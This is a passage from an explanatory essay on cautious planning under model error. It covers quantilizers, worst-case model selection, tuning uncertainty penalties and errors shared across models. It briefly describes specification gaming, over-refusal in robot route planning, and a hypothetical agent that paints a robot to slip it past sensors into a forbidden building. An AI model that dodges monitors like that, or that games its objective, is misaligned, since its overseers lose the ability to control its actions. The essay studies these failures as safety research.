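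*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that ends the imagined run with zero reward instead of a large penalty. This deters the planner only if continuing would be worth more than zero. If the town counted each day's delay as a negative reward, a plan that led into unknown territory would appear to prevent all further delays, so the planner would favor it.

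Robust planning prepares for the worst of several models. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that ranks its world models by probability, keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their total probability to exceed a level β, and plans for the worst of those. It sometimes asks a mentor to choose its action instead.

For example, a town might give a 60% probability to a model in which a roundabout saves 50 hours a day, 30% to one in which it saves 20, and 10% to one in which it loses 100. With β at 0.8, the town keeps the first two models and builds the roundabout, because both predict a gain. With β at 0.95, it also keeps the third model and doesn't build, because that model predicts a loss. If the probabilities are right, the town then gives up an average gain of 26 hours a day.

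### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which limits expected harm even if nobody knows where the model is wrong (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the designs competent engineers might draw, each with the probability that they would choose it. It ranks these actions by predicted value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

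Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) the harm it would do, which is zero or more. The kept actions have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. It never picks the rest. (If the last action only partly fits into the top fraction, it gets whatever probability remains.) So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

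expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If q is 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. The proof doesn't depend on how the model ranks the actions, so the limit holds even if the model ranks the most harmful ones first.

Suppose competent engineers are equally likely to draw any of 1,000 designs. One design would cause a disastrous loss of 10,000 hours, the others would do no harm, and the model gives the disastrous design the highest score. The last column shows the average score of the designs each rule might pick, in standard deviations above the mean, for normally distributed scores.

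| Rule | Chance of disaster | Expected harm, hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any design at random | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1% | 100 | 1.75 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 10% | 1,000 | 2.64 |
| Always pick the top design | 100% | 10,000 | 3.24 |

When q is 0.1, the town gets 54% of the improvement in score that a full search would bring, with a hundredth of the expected harm. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that no other strategy has a higher expected score under the same limit on harm. If no action may become more than ten times as likely as it originally was, the highest expected score comes from making the top-scoring actions ten times as likely and dropping the rest.

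*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is probably safe even though nobody has checked it. But if 100 of the 1,000 designs were disastrous and the model ranked all of them at the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would always pick a disaster. Its expected harm would be 10,000 hours, ten times the trusted distribution's 1,000, and the town would be no safer than if it always built the top design. *Embedded Agency* also asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

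A distribution can also be harmless on average yet unsafe to select from. Suppose half the usual actions gain 1,000 hours and half lose 1,000, for an average of zero. A quantilizer with a bad model might pick only from the losing half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if a score can fail to reflect unlimited gains as well as unlimited losses, only copying the trusted distribution exactly has any guarantee.

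Repeated decisions weaken the limit too. If a disaster requires a particular choice of junction and of signals, two separate quantilizers with q = 0.1 can make that combination a hundred times as likely. With six such decisions, a disastrous combination can become a million times as likely. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once keeps the factor at ten, but leaves less room to improve each choice.

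Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty objectives. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned its reward for leaning forwards, so an agent that maximised the reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring of 3,835 human demonstrations, and one with q at 0.01 did much better than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, a car between two hills and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. On all three tasks, they beat the agent that maximised the reward.

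The limit on harm also rises as q gets smaller and the quantilizer becomes more capable. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, argues that quantilizing has little advantage over sampling from the trusted distribution, because any increase in power also increases the danger. The table shows this trade-off but doesn't support the post's conclusion. Going from random choice to q = 0.1 adds 90 hours of expected harm and raises the score by 1.75 standard deviations, which may be worthwhile if the better designs save enough time.

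### When caution costs too much

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an AI system optimise less strongly would reduce its performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard, because it would weaken all of the system's planning. It presents shorter planning horizons as a more promising option.

Recent experiments show how hard it is to choose the right amount of caution. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested penalising a language model for responses whose quality was uncertain. A penalty weight of 0 did not protect against the model exploiting errors in the measure of quality, 10 worked best, and 50 prevented stable learning. The uncertainty was about the objective rather than a world model, but the pattern is the same as for the road widening.

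*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) tested route planning for damaged robots. As the researchers lowered the acceptable risk from 10% to 5% to 2%, the best penalty they tried rose from 0.3 to 1 to 10 on a four-legged robot and from 1 to 3 to 10 on a humanoid. A single fixed penalty would therefore be too low at some risk levels or too high at others. Another method predicted each route's outcome and adjusted its safety margin to the acceptable risk. At 2%, it declined 71.5% of the humanoid's missions and rejected every route in 6 of the 20 data splits.

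Declining a mission is safe only if nothing bad happens when the robot stays put. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts a planner that stays safe by never acting with one that maximises expected value and often suffers poor outcomes. But the default can itself be harmful, as when a doctor leaves a dying patient untreated, and a planner that is pessimistic only about new plans will choose it too often.

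One reply is to apply the same caution to the default of doing nothing. Suppose a town expects to lose 400 hours a day if it does nothing, give or take 100, and 380 if it builds a roundabout, give or take 40. If the town adds the uncertainty only to the roundabout's estimate, it compares 420 with 400 and does nothing. Adding the uncertainty to both estimates makes the comparison 420 with 500, so the town builds the roundabout.

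Caution shouldn't stop a planner from learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that too much pessimism prevents a system from collecting the evidence that would reduce its uncertainty. They describe COPlanner, a method that penalises uncertainty when it plans but seeks out uncertain situations when it explores. A town taking this approach might refuse to make an unfamiliar layout permanent but try it with cones for a month. They also recommend reporting how many plans a safeguard rejects alongside how many accidents it prevents, since a system that constantly stops hasn't resolved the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

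A calibrated planner whose only goal is good average results needs no extra pessimism, because shrinkage has already corrected its estimates. Further caution protects against estimates that are still wrong, and it is more useful when a loss would be permanent.

### An error with no warning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check that can block the planner's commands, but warn that the check may repeat the planner's error if both rely on the same camera or map. They also warn that a system may detect unfamiliar scenes and still predict a wrong braking distance with high confidence. Small differences between predictions and observations don't prove that the system is safe.

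A penalty fails in the same way if the planner doesn't expect to incur it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives the example of an agent that incurs a penalty if one of its robots enters the building that houses its computer. Suppose the agent's model wrongly predicts that sensors won't detect a robot covered in pink polka dots. The agent may then paint a robot and send it in. The sensors detect the robot and the agent learns from its mistake, but by then the robot is inside. The paper describes this sequence of errors as unlikely.

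Suppose the town plans a bridge on ground that every geological map shows as solid rock, but the maps are wrong and the ground is clay. All of the town's models use these maps, so their predictions agree and a penalty on uncertainty has no effect. The errors on past projects don't reveal the problem, because none of them stood on this clay. The bridge passes its load tests, because the clay takes ten years to give way. A quantilizer doesn't rely on detecting that the model is wrong, but it picks from designs that competent engineers would produce, and they would have used the same maps.
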